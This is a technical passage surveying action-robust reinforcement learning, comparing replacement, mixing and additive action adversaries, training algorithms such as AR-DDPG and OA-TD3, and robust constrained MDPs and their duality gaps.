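*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) defines the value of a state as the value of the matrix game that remains when the state is held fixed. This value can be found with a linear program that maximizes the lowest column average over three action probabilities. The solution gives the actions −1 and 1 a probability of ½ each, for column averages of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.82.

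With this step, policy iteration works again, and each round multiplies the error in the value by at most γ. The adversary in the example now settles on 0. But 1, −1 and the coin all earn 0.81 against that adversary, and an arbitrary best reply may still guarantee only 0.64, so the agent has to take its policy from the max-min problem.

When the model is unknown, minimax-Q learning can estimate the values from experience. Littman introduced it in 1994 for zero-sum games in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it works like ordinary Q-learning, except that it solves a linear program to value the next state. It converges to the correct values if the learner tries every combination of state and actions infinitely often and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. One drawback, according to the survey, is that the learner sticks to the equilibrium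 policy even against a weak opponent. If the disturbance in the squared-action game is a constant push of 1, the coin earns 0.82 on average, whereas always playing 1 earns 1.

All of these methods are hard to scale. A robot with six joints and five torque levels per joint has 15,625 actions, so the matrix for a single state has about 244 million entries. In a PR-MDP, the same state requires only the highest and lowest of 15,625 Q-values. In an NR-MDP, unlike in a general game, the reward and the next state depend only on the executed action u, so a learner can store Q(s, u) and fill in the matrix from it. It still has to solve the max-min problem.

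The classical policy iteration for such games, published by Hoffman and Karp in 1966, also solves a complete MDP in every round. PR-PI does too, so the additional burden is the matrix games. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) cites a result that the number of MDPs Hoffman and Karp's algorithm has to solve can grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

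Naive policy iteration avoids these MDPs and takes less computation. *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) describes how the algorithm computes the value of the current pair of policies, uses this value to set up the matrix game in each state, and solves that game with two linear programs to get the next pair. Van der Wal showed in 1978 that the algorithm doesn't always converge. Winnicki and Srikant restore convergence by having the players look several steps ahead when they choose new policies, and prove that the error then falls exponentially for every discounted zero-sum game with simultaneous moves. Each step of lookahead adds more matrix games to solve, but the amount of computation need not depend on the number of states and actions if the game has a suitable linear structure.

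For neural networks, one option is to use noise to search for an approximate randomised policy. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) applies an NR-MDP to drones and adds Langevin noise to the training loss to find a mixed equilibrium. Tessler and colleagues instead train deterministic networks on both models, and acknowledge that this is a heuristic for NR-MDPs.

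### Adding a perturbation instead of mixing

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues use a simpler kind of disturbance. The agent's command keeps its full weight and the adversary adds a vector δ to it, so the machine carries out

u = a + δ, with every component of δ between −ε and ε.

A Markov decision process in which an adversary adds a bounded perturbation to every action has been called an action-adversarial MDP. The bound ε applies to each motor separately, so on a robot with six motors the adversary can change all six commands by up to ε at once. The bound is the same for weak and strong commands.

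If every component of the action lies between −1 and 1, an NR-MDP with β = 0.1 is the additive model with ε = 0.1 in which the agent may only command values between −0.9 and 0.9. Without this restriction on its commands, the agent can guarantee at least as much return in the additive model as in an NR-MDP with β = ε.

Commands near the limit need an extra rule, which Nie and colleagues do not give. With ε = 0.1, a command of 1 may become 1.1, which a real motor limited to the range from −1 to 1 can't deliver. In the squared-action game, the best deterministic policy guarantees 0.9² = 0.81 with or without a limit on the executed action. Choosing between −1 and 1 by coin flip guarantees 1 if the executed action may exceed the limit. If the motor clips the action to its range, a push in either direction weakens one of the two actions and can't strengthen the other, so the guarantee drops to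 (1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.905 and the benefit of randomising falls by about half.

To train against the worst perturbation, a designer could treat the adversary as a second learner. With the agent fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is δ and its reward is the negative of the agent's. But a second learner needs its own samples and computing time. Nie and colleagues avoid this with what they call the optimal adversary-aware Bellman operator, which turns an estimate Q of the worst-case value into a better one:

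(T̃^π Q)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_{s′} [ min_δ E_{a′∼π(s′)} Q(s′, a′ + δ) ].

Here a is the action the machine has just carried out, and the adversary acts again from the next state onwards. In that state, the operator uses the single δ that does the most harm on average over the agent's possible actions a′. The minimum is outside this average, so the adversary chooses δ before it sees which action the agent draws, as in the NR-MDP.

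The operator is a contraction, like the right-hand side of the PR-MDP's optimality equation. Each application reduces the largest difference between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous size, because neither the average over a′ nor the minimum over δ can increase that difference. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore converges from any starting estimate to the policy's true value against the strongest adversary, without a separate model of that adversary.

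Optimal adversary-aware policy iteration (OA-PI) alternates this evaluation with an improvement step, in which the new policy maximises min_δ E_a Q(s, a + δ). A policy improvement theorem justifies this step. If switching to a new policy for one step and then returning to the old one doesn't lower the worst-case value in any state, then following the new policy throughout doesn't lower it either. The proof applies the one-step comparison at each successive state until the old policy no longer appears in the formula.

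### Does the additive method reach the best policy?

Nie and colleagues go on to claim that OA-PI converges to the optimal policy from any starting point. Their proof considers the moment when the values stop improving. It writes the value of a state as

max_a min_δ Q(s, a + δ),

with a maximum over single actions, although the agent's policies may be random. Two lines later the same value appears as min_δ max_a Q(s, a + δ), and the proof gives no reason for the change of order.

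In the squared-action game with ε = 0.1 and no clipping, the first expression is 0.81 and the second is 1, because an agent that moves after the adversary can always push in the same direction as the perturbation. Always playing 1 has a worst-case value of 0.81 and satisfies only the first equation, while the coin-flip policy has a worst-case value of 1 and satisfies only the second. The proof therefore fails for both deterministic and randomized policies.

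The conclusion can still hold if the policy class is stated precisely. Suppose the improvement step may choose any probability distribution over actions and solves the max-min problem exactly in every state. Once the values stop improving, they satisfy

V(s) = max_p min_δ E_{a∼p} Q(s, a + δ).

The right-hand side is again a contraction, so the equation has a unique solution, which is the best worst-case value. The proof does not require swapping the maximum and the minimum. If the class contains only deterministic policies, the same reasoning gives the best deterministic policy, which earns 0.81 in the example, although 1 is possible in the larger class. Starting from the policy that always plays 1, OA-PI would switch to the coin-flip policy in the larger class but keep the starting policy in the smaller one.

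Neither version of the argument covers a neural network, because a change that improves its policy in one state may worsen it in another, and gradient steps don't solve the max-min problem exactly. The argument therefore doesn't cover the practical algorithms OA-TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, and OA-PPO, which trains a randomised one. Nie and colleagues themselves mention two other limitations: their method covers only continuous actions, and ε stays fixed for a whole episode, although real disturbances may grow or fade.

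### Replacement, mixing and addition compared

Replacement and mixing can produce the same average action. If the agent commands 1, the adversary plays −1 and α = β = 0.1, the average executed action is 0.8 in both models. The NR-MDP executes 0.8 at every step, while the PR-MDP executes 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. If Q were linear in the executed action, the two models would be equivalent.

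Mixing and replacement have different effects when a task has an error threshold, as real tasks often do. Suppose a vehicle mounts the kerb only if its steering is off by more than 0.5. Mixing with β = 0.1 changes a command by at most 0.2, so it can never cause this, but replacement can cause it in one step out of ten. If a robot inserting a peg tolerates an error of only 0.05, mixing can spoil every attempt, while replacement leaves nine out of ten untouched.

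The models also differ in how long a disturbance lasts. Tessler and colleagues associate replacing the action, as in a PR-MDP, with a sudden push, and mixing the actions, as in an NR-MDP, with a constant force. At α = 0.1, the chance that the next five steps are all overrides is 1 in 100,000, so long disturbances have little weight in a PR-MDP. An adversary in an NR-MDP can push in the same direction for the whole run. It can also reverse direction at every step, unlike a constant force, so a policy built for the worst case may be more cautious than a constant force requires.

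The table compares the three models for a single motor with commands between −1 and 1. The rewards are for the squared-action game with α, β and ε all equal to 0.1.

| | Replacement (PR-MDP) | Mixing (NR-MDP) | Addition (action-adversarial MDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | a, or ā with probability α | (1−β)a + βā | a + δ |
| Largest change to a command | 1 + \|a\| | β(1 + \|a\|) | ε |
| Frequency | a fraction α of steps on average | every step | every step |
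| Persistence | overrides are independent from step to step | can keep one direction throughout | can keep one direction throughout |
| Optimal policy | deterministic | may have to randomise | may have to randomise |
| Best guarantee, deterministic policy | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Best guarantee, randomised policy | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00, or 0.905 with clipping |
| Work per state in an improvement step | a separate maximum or minimum | a max-min problem | a max-min problem |

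## How are neural-network controllers trained against an action adversary?

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 continuous observations, and the four-legged Ant has 27, so their controllers use neural networks instead of tables of values. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard method from 2015, a network called the actor maps each state to a single action. A second network, the critic, estimates the Q-value of any action in that state. The algorithm uses the slope of this estimate with respect to the action to adjust the actor's weights toward actions with higher estimated values.

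Tessler and colleagues add a third network for the adversary, which takes the same state as input and outputs its own action. They call the result Action-Robust DDPG (AR-DDPG).

### One critic for two opponents

At each step of the simulation, AR-DDPG does the following, with μ(s) for the actor's action and μ̄(s) for the adversary's.

1. It carries out a joint action: one of the two in a PR-MDP, their blend in an NR-MDP. The algorithm usually adds some noise for exploration, and it stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state in a memory.
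2. It draws a batch of stored steps, moves the actor towards actions with higher Q-values, and moves the critic's estimates towards a target y. It does this N times.
3. It moves the adversary once, towards actions with lower Q-values.

The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the joint policy in the next state:

PR-MDP: y = r + γ [ (1−α) Q(s′, μ(s′)) + α Q(s′, μ̄(s′)) ],

NR-MDP: y = r + γ Q(s′, (1−β)μ(s′) + βμ̄(s′)).

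One critic is enough because it rates executed actions, whichever player chose them. In a PR-MDP, the gradients of the expected return are

actor: (1−α) E[ ∇μ(s) ∇Q(s, a) ] at a = μ(s),

adversary: α E[ ∇μ̄(s) ∇Q(s, ā) ] at ā = μ̄(s).

The first factor in each average is the change in the action per change in the network's parameters, and the second is the change in value per change in the action. In an NR-MDP, the weights are 1−β and β, and both players use the slope of Q at the blended action.

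The squared-action game from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose the actor starts at 0.5, the adversary starts at −0.2, and α = β = 0.1. In the PR-MDP, the actor moves towards 1 and the adversary towards 0, which gives the optimal value of 0.9. In the NR-MDP, the blended action is 0.43, where the reward has a positive slope, so the actor moves up to 1 and the adversary down to −1. The reward ends at 0.64, below the 0.81 that a coin flip guarantees.

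A small α also slows the adversary's learning. With α = 0.1 and ten actor steps per adversary step, the actor's parameters move 90 times as far as the adversary's if their gradients are equally large before weighting. Tessler and colleagues compare the weights to a change of learning rate. Optimisers that rescale each gradient by its typical size, such as Adam, would largely cancel the effect of the weights, and the number of steps would then matter more.

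### Which guarantees are lost?

The convergence proof for Soft PR-PI assumes finitely many states, exact values and an agent that finds its best reply in every round. AR-DDPG meets none of these conditions on a simulated robot, where it takes N gradient steps instead of finding the best reply and uses a critic's estimates instead of exact values. Tessler and colleagues therefore call AR-DDPG a heuristic for PR-MDPs, as well as for NR-MDPs, which the proof does not cover.

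Gradient steps can also leave the adversary at a local optimum, where its action is only slightly harmful and any small change would make it less so, even though a much more harmful action exists further away. A low loss against the trained adversary therefore doesn't prove that the policy is robust. AR-DDPG also doesn't provide a certificate like the one from ARRLC, so the only way to estimate a policy's worst case is to attack it.

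### The training experiments of 2019

Tessler and colleagues tuned their settings on Hopper, trying 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for α and β, and 2, 5, 10 and 20 actor steps per adversary step. They also compared training with no exploration noise, with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise on the actions, which drifts from step to step, and with noise on the networks' weights. They trained each configuration from five random seeds and ran the final policies for 100 episodes without an adversary, on robots with masses that had not occurred in training. They therefore chose settings that coped well with a changed mass, which may not be the best settings against changed actions.

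PR-MDP training worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse outside that range. NR-MDP training was often competitive but showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could change the result drastically. For later tests, Tessler and colleagues chose α = 0.1, ten actor steps per adversary step and weight noise for the PR-MDP. For the NR-MDP, they chose β = 0.1, one actor step per adversary step and drifting action noise, although their list of tested ratios does not include 1:1.

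PR-MDP training beat ordinary DDPG even without exploration noise, apparently because the adversary's actions supplied enough variety. To test how much these actions contributed, Tessler and colleagues kept the update rules but let only the actor control the robot. The adversary then affected only the updates, which would spare a real robot many bad actions. NR-MDP training kept its advantage and lost only a little stability, but PR-MDP training also needed the adversary's actions in the data.

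A likely reason is that a critic can only rate an action reliably if it has data on similar ones. At β = 0.1 the blended action stays close to the actor's choice, so ordinary exploration provides that data. In a PR-MDP, the adversary may choose actions that the actor never tries.

Another experiment reversed the ratio, with several adversary steps for each actor step. In theory the order of play makes no difference in a PR-MDP, but the more fully trained adversary made the results worse. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: the actor received fewer updates because the total number of steps was the same, or the stronger adversary may have driven training to a poor solution sooner. A run with an equal number of actor updates would have distinguished between them. The result shows that a stronger adversary in training need not produce a better controller. It doesn't contradict the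 theorem, which concerns exact solutions.

With the settings from Hopper, both versions beat DDPG in most of the other simulated tasks when random actions replaced some of the chosen ones. They also did better with no disturbance, which Tessler and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect. But in InvertedPendulum, where the controller has to balance a pole, PR-MDP training did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suspect that the settings didn't suit the task, or that an adversary with α = 0.1 was too strong for the agent to learn to balance at all.

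### Training without an adversary network

An adversary network fills part of the memory with failures when it controls the robot. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) presents two algorithms that do not use an adversary network. OA-TD3 extends TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG, and OA-PPO extends PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy.

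Both add a second critic, Q_adv, for the worst-case value that the optimal adversary-aware operator computes. In OA-TD3 its target is

y_adv = r + γ min_δ Q_adv(s′, μ(s′) + δ).

The algorithm searches for the minimum by projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves each component of δ a small distance in the direction that lowers Q_adv, and clips the result to the permitted range:

δ ← clip( δ − η sign(∇Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ)), −ε, ε ).

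The formula in the paper has a plus sign, which would make the search find the most helpful perturbation. Nie and colleagues use 15 to 20 moves and set η to ε divided by that number. With ε = 0.2 and 20 moves, each move shifts each component by 0.01. If the search starts at zero, a component reaches the edge of its range only if every move shifts it in the same direction. Like an adversary network, the search can miss a more harmful perturbation that lies beyond a rise in Q_adv.

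During training, OA-TD3 executes the actor's own actions with ordinary exploration noise and never applies the attack. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per motor, while the attack can shift all motors by 0.2 at once. The second critic therefore has little data on some of the actions it must rate.

The actor maximises a weighted sum of the ordinary and the worst-case value:

ω Q(s, μ(s)) + (1−ω) Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ*),

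where δ* is the perturbation that PGD found. Suppose one action is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst attack, and another is worth 8 and 6. The second action wins if ω is below two thirds, and the first wins above that. For any ω above 0 the policy is thus a compromise between the two values.

The two parts of the sum may pull the actor's weights in opposite directions. OA-TD3 checks whether the two gradients, g₁ and g₂, have a negative inner product. If so, it removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other:

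g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂, and likewise for g₂.

For example, let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their plain average is (0, 0.5), which raises the worst-case value but leaves the ordinary value unchanged. After projection the gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), with an average of (0.25, 0.75). A small step in that direction raises both values.

OA-PPO needs no projection. PPO normally scores an action by its advantage A(s, a), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. OA-PPO replaces this score with ωA(s, a) + (1−ω)Q_adv(s, a + δ*). The second term is a full value rather than a difference from an average, so ω = 0.5 doesn't necessarily give the two terms equal influence. The search for δ* starts from the action the policy has already drawn, so the adversary here can respond to the draw, unlike the adversary in the OA-PI theory.

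### How well do they withstand attacks?

Nie and colleagues trained controllers for five simulated robots and two simpler tasks, with at least ten random seeds per method. They tested them without an attack and with four kinds of perturbation:

- random values between −ε and ε
- random choices between −ε and ε themselves
- the perturbation that minimises an ordinary critic (Min-Q)
- the perturbation that minimises a worst-case critic (Min-OA-Q)

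For the last two, they trained a new critic against each finished policy. They compared OA-TD3 with plain TD3, TD3 trained with random action noise, and Tessler and colleagues' NR-MDP and PR-MDP methods, reporting the better score of those two methods in each case. The table gives average returns per episode, with ε = 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the others.

| Task | Attack | TD3 | TD3 with noise | NR/PR-MDP | OA-TD3 |
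|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | none | 5548 | 5330 | 705 | 6228 |
| | Min-Q | 3435 | 3283 | 184 | 4928 |
| | Min-OA-Q | 719 | 2130 | 56 | 2853 |
| Walker2d | none | 3953 | 3830 | 2616 | 4725 |
| | Min-Q | 1938 | 3189 | 2389 | 4006 |
| | Min-OA-Q | 740 | 1064 | 1070 | 1172 |
| Hopper | none | 3155 | 2887 | 2865 | 3618 |
| | Min-Q | 1110 | 1149 | 2381 | 2554 |
| | Min-OA-Q | 621 | 778 | 806 | 914 |
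| HalfCheetah | none | 9745 | 11167 | 1461 | 12088 |
| | Min-Q | 5984 | 6379 | 1323 | 7786 |
| | Min-OA-Q | 2941 | 2902 | 676 | 3228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest score in every row, but the strongest attack still reduces its return by about three quarters in Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Its lead under that attack is also uncertain, because its range overlaps with plain TD3's in Walker2d (1172 ± 317 against 740 ± 281) and HalfCheetah. Its gains against the Min-Q attack are much clearer.

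OA-PPO did better on Hopper, where its score fell from 3413 to 2575 under the strongest attack, while plain PPO's fell from 3180 to 1473. On Ant, OA-PPO fell from 3135 to 523 and PPO from 2964 to −114. A version of OA-PPO with an ordinary critic instead of the worst-case one scored −40 under that attack, so the worst-case critic seems to matter. Gradient projection also matters. Without it, OA-TD3 scored 1025 on Hopper under the Min-Q attack, slightly less than plain TD3.

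The very low NR/PR-MDP scores are hard to reconcile with the improvements that Tessler and colleagues reported in 2019. For NR/PR-MDP, Nie and colleagues used the settings recommended in the 2019 paper, which came from Hopper, but they tuned ε and ω for their own method in each task. Without an attack, the older methods scored 9% below TD3 in Hopper, their smallest loss, and 87% below it in Ant. Much of the gap may therefore come from tuning.

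In a small maze where a ball has to roll to a goal, plain TD3 learns to steer the ball close to the walls, where a slight push causes a collision. OA-TD3 learns a path farther from the walls.

Testing a controller with a PGD attack could miss the same weaknesses that training with PGD missed. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports a different test, in which the experimenters freeze the trained controller and continue to train an adversary against it. They ran this test on four simulated tasks with five seeds each.

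 The test fits action adversaries too, because a newly trained network may find harmful sequences that PGD overlooks.

OA-TD3 needs more computing time than TD3 but does not reduce nominal reward. For the same number of steps, it took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, mostly because of the PGD searches, and OA-PPO took nearly twice as long as PPO. Both needed fewer steps than the plain algorithms to match their returns without an attack. In Walker2d, OA-TD3 matched TD3's return after 501,000 steps and 2.7 hours, whereas a full TD3 run took 1.87 hours.

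The designer also has to choose ε and ω for each task. Nie and colleagues searched between 0.1 and 0.3 for ε and between 0.4 and 0.6 for ω. The best ω was lower for strong attacks than for weak ones. A Walker2d policy trained for ε = 0.2 scored 4099 under the strongest attack with ε = 0.1, but only 351 with ε = 0.4.

### Adjusting the adversary's strength

An adversary of fixed strength can be too strong early in training and may leave the agent nothing to learn from, as in InvertedPendulum. Several recent methods start with a weak adversary. For uncertain transitions, *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enlarges the uncertainty set only once the agent has made enough progress. For drones, *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* raises the strength of the attack in fixed increments. At each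 level, it trains the critic to keep the distribution of its prediction errors close to that of the previous level.

Strength can also vary from state to state. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross. A strong attack on the bridge makes the task impossible, while the same attack on open ground does little harm. They therefore limit the attack so that a fraction f of the difference between the unattacked and the worst-case value remains achievable:

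Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + f (Q_unattacked − Q_worst).

If an action is worth 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst attack, f = 0.3 means the best response to the attack must still earn at least 3. The limit can also remove the agent's reason for caution. If a ledge is worth 10 and an inland path 8, and the worst attack reduces both to 0, the limited attack leaves them worth 3 and 2.4, so the agent still takes the ledge. Schott and colleagues acknowledge this effect for very large uncertainty sets. Their method needs another critic to estimate the return for each size of attack, and their gridworld example attacks the transitions, not the actions.

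*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on action faults. Its method first trains a legged robot's controller on fault-free recorded data, penalizing departures from the recorded actions. This gives the controller little chance to learn to compensate for faults. If a motor delivers only 70% of each command, the controller has to command about 0.71 to get 0.5, and the recordings may contain no such command in that state.

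In a second phase, Ayabe and colleagues drop the penalty and continue training in simulation with faults. With probability q, the simulator changes the command a to a + δa, with a separate δ for each motor, so δ = −0.3 reduces a motor to 70% of its command. They find harmful values of δ beforehand with differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly combines and selects candidate solutions. Unlike AR-DDPG, their algorithm stores the commanded action instead of the executed one, so the critic learns the value of a command when faults may alter it.

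Ayabe and colleagues compare two ways to raise q. A linear schedule increases it steadily, while an adaptive schedule adjusts it according to a moving average of the controller's performance. They report that fine-tuning made controllers more robust than training only on recordings or only in simulation, and that it converged faster than training from scratch. The linear schedule reduced performance when there were no faults, and the adaptive one lessened that loss.

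The method requires a data set, a search for harmful faults and further training with those faults. The adaptive schedule changes how often faults occur but not how severe they are. The search targets the controller from the first phase, so the faults it finds may no longer be the worst ones once the controller has adapted. Robustness was greatest when the faults in testing matched those in fine-tuning, so a designer still needs a good idea of which faults to expect.

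## How do cost limits change the problem?

A walking robot may have to keep its joint speeds below a limit while it earns its reward. An override can break the limit even if the robot's own commands never would, so the budget has to cover the adversary's actions too. A constrained PR-MDP is a robust constrained MDP in which the uncertainty comes from overrides:

max_π min_π̄ J_r(π_mix) subject to max_π̄ J_c(π_mix) ≤ d.

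Here π_mix is again the mixture of the agent's policy π and the adversary's policy π̄. The adversary that causes the worst reward may differ from the one that causes the worst cost.

For a given policy, the worst-case cost from state s onwards is

V_c(s) = (1−α) Σ_a π(a | s) Q_c(s, a) + α max_b Q_c(s, b),

where Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_c(s′), summed over next states s′.

As with rewards, the agent's and the adversary's parts are separate. In a constrained NR-MDP, the equation becomes

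V_c(s) = max_b E[ Q_c(s, (1−β)a + βb) ], with a drawn from π.

For an added perturbation, a + δ takes the place of the blend.

Some budgets are too small for any policy. A designer can check this in a PR-MDP before training by computing the lowest worst-case cost that any policy achieves:

V_min(s) = (1−α) min_a Q_min(s, a) + α max_b Q_min(s, b).

This is an unconstrained PR-MDP with the negative cost as its reward, so the methods described earlier solve it. If V_min exceeds d in the initial state, the designer has to change the machine, the task or the budget.

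### A risky action with a limited budget

Suppose a robot chooses once between a risky action, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward and cost of 0. An adversary overrides the robot's choice with probability 0.1, and the expected cost can be at most 0.5. If the robot chooses the risky action with probability q, the adversary can raise the expected cost to 0.9q + 0.1 by also choosing it, so q can be at most 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The adversary can instead choose the safe action, which reduces the expected reward to 0.9q × 10, or 4.0 at the largest allowed q.

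| Agent's risk probability q | Reward, adversary plays safe | Cost, adversary plays safe | Reward, adversary plays risky | Cost, adversary plays risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.444 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.556 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Without a budget, the agent would always take the risk, and a deterministic policy would be optimal, as in every unconstrained PR-MDP. With the budget, the best policy has to randomise, because a deterministic agent would have to choose the safe action every time, for a guaranteed reward of 0 instead of 4.0.

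Even if the robot never takes the risk itself, its worst-case cost is at least 0.1, so no policy is feasible for a smaller budget.

The adversary that lowers the reward plays the safe action, and the one that raises the cost plays the risky action. No single adversary can cause both a reward of 4.0 and a cost of 0.5, because the reward in this example is always ten times the cost. A robot that uses its whole budget of 0.5 therefore earns 5.0. The reward of at least 4.0 and the cost of at most 0.5 are both valid guarantees, but a designer who expects both worst cases at once will be too pessimistic. The designer might, for example, reject this robot for a machine that always earns 4.5 at a cost of 0.5.

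Bounded perturbations are easier to handle if the cost has a threshold. Suppose a motor incurs a cost of 1 whenever its torque exceeds 0.8. In an NR-MDP with β = 0.1, an agent that commands 7/9 (about 0.778) gets a torque between 0.6 and 0.8, so its worst-case cost is zero. With an added perturbation of up to 0.1, a command of 0.7 gives the same range. In a PR-MDP with α = 0.1, leaving a margin below the threshold doesn't help, because an override can apply full torque whatever the agent commands.

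### How small risks add up

Budgets usually apply to a whole run, so the time a robot spends near a hazard matters. Suppose every override beside a ledge causes a fall. The chance of falling within n steps is then

1 − (1−α)ⁿ.

With an override probability of α = 0.02 and a 10% limit on the risk of falling, the robot may spend five steps beside the ledge, for a risk of 9.6%. A sixth step would raise the risk to 11.4%. To spend 50 steps there, the robot would need an override probability of at most about 0.0021, almost ten times lower.

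A discount factor can understate this risk because it gives later falls less weight. With γ = 0.9, seven steps beside the ledge have a discounted cost of 0.099, which is within a budget of 0.1, but the chance of a fall is 13.2%. A designer who wants to limit the probability of an accident should therefore leave the cost undiscounted, even if the reward is discounted.

### Why one adversary may not be enough

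*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) uses a Lagrangian method to train an agent against a single adversary that minimises the reward minus λ times the cost. The adversary is a learned model of the transitions that must stay close to the nominal model. It starts at the nominal model and gradually becomes harsher, so that the agent doesn't face the worst dynamics from the beginning. Earlier work had protected either the reward or the cost. Bossens reports better results with the combined objective in inventory and navigation tasks, and the best results when the adversary also became harsher gradually.

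In the example of the robot with the risky action, the adversary adds 10 to the reward and 1 to the cost when it plays risky. It therefore plays safe when λ is below 10 and risky when λ is above 10. If λ is slightly below 10 and the designer measures the cost against this adversary, the cost appears to be 0.9q, so the budget seems to allow q = 0.556 and a reward of 5.0. Against an adversary that plays risky, the same policy has a cost of 0.6, which exceeds the budget.

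The combined problem also gives the wrong value. If the multiplier is fixed before the agent and the adversary choose, the best multiplier is 10 and the value is 5.0, but no policy within the budget can guarantee more than 4.0. With two separate adversaries, one for each quantity, the Lagrangian gives 4.0.

### Can two adversaries close the gap?

Two adversaries are enough for a single decision, but not in general. In an ordinary constrained MDP, strong duality between the policy and the multiplier holds if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. This is because an agent that randomises separately in each state can achieve any weighted average of two policies' rewards and costs.

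In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Their example is a machine with two states. In the home state, one action keeps the machine there, and the other moves it to the second state with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The second state always leads back home. Each step at home earns a reward of 1, and the discounted total of visits to the second state must be at least ρ. The reward is therefore lowest when the probability of moving is high, while the constraint is hardest to meet when that probability is low.

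For γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the formulas in the proof give a best worst-case reward of 1.727 if the policy is chosen first and 1.755 if the multiplier is. This gap is small but enough to prove the theorem. The paper gives a gap of 21/22 for ρ = 1, which is meaningless because no policy can guarantee a total above 0.22. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

Bossens and Nitanda assume Slater's condition, which requires that for every model in the uncertainty set, some policy satisfies the constraints by a positive margin. They state that this implies a zero duality gap, which is true for each model on its own. But when the worst model depends on the policy, the two-state machine has a gap at ρ = 0.1 even though it meets the condition.

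The proof by Ma and colleagues does not cover action overrides. In their machine, the action for staying at home always works, whereas an override could move the machine against the agent's choice. If overrides replace the uncertain probability, the gap disappears, because the guaranteed reward becomes a concave function of the guaranteed visits. Ganguly and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for adversaries with actions of their own, but neither they nor Ma and colleagues work out an example with overrides.

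A small change to the risky-action example shows that overrides can cause a gap too. Suppose the robot gets two chances to take the risk, and the task ends as soon as it carries out the risky action. It takes the risk with probability q₁ at the first chance and q₂ at the second. The worst-case values are then

reward: 10 [ 1 − (1 − 0.9q₁)(1 − 0.9q₂) ],

cost: 1 − 0.81 (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

With a budget of 0.5, the best choice is q₁ = q₂ = 0.214, which guarantees a reward of 3.49. The robot can guarantee 3.79 with the same worst-case cost of 0.5 if it flips one biased coin at the start and remembers the result. With probability 0.383 it takes the risk at every chance, and otherwise it always plays safe. The value of the problem in which the multiplier is chosen first is also 3.79, so strong duality fails for robots that randomise separately at each chance.

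Flipping a single coin at the start of the episode helps because the robot may get a second chance to take the risk. If an override blocks the first attempt, a robot that has already decided to take the risk tries again, while one that makes a new random choice usually doesn't. According to Ma and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that strong duality holds for agents that draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode. This solution requires that the agent keep to the drawn policy for the whole episode and that the adversary not know which policy was drawn.

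A duality gap removes the usual reason for expecting a Lagrangian method to succeed, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove every such method will fail on every problem.

### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Ma and colleagues avoid the multiplier. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), treats the reward as one more constraint, with a threshold d₀ that rises during training. It writes each constraint as a worst-case value that must be at least dᵢ, so a cost limit becomes a lower limit on the negative cost. In each round, RRPO estimates the worst-case reward and every worst-case constraint value, then does one of the following, with a tolerance δ.

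1. If a constraint value is more than δ below its threshold, it changes the policy to raise that value.
2. If all constraints are satisfied within δ but the reward is more than δ below d₀, it changes the policy to raise the reward.
3. If the reward and all constraints reach their thresholds within δ, it saves the policy and sets d₀ to the policy's reward.

RRPO raises a value by multiplying each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated worst-case Q-value, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The published pseudocode doesn't change the policy in the third case, so with exact estimates it would save the same policy repeatedly. A working version needs an extra step, such as another attempt to raise the reward.

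RRPO adapts an earlier algorithm, CRPO, which also switches between reward and constraints but returns a random choice among the feasible policies it has found instead of keeping track of the best one. In a comparison on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the reward of CRPO's output policy varied much more than that of RRPO's, even though Ma and colleagues gave both algorithms worst-case estimates.

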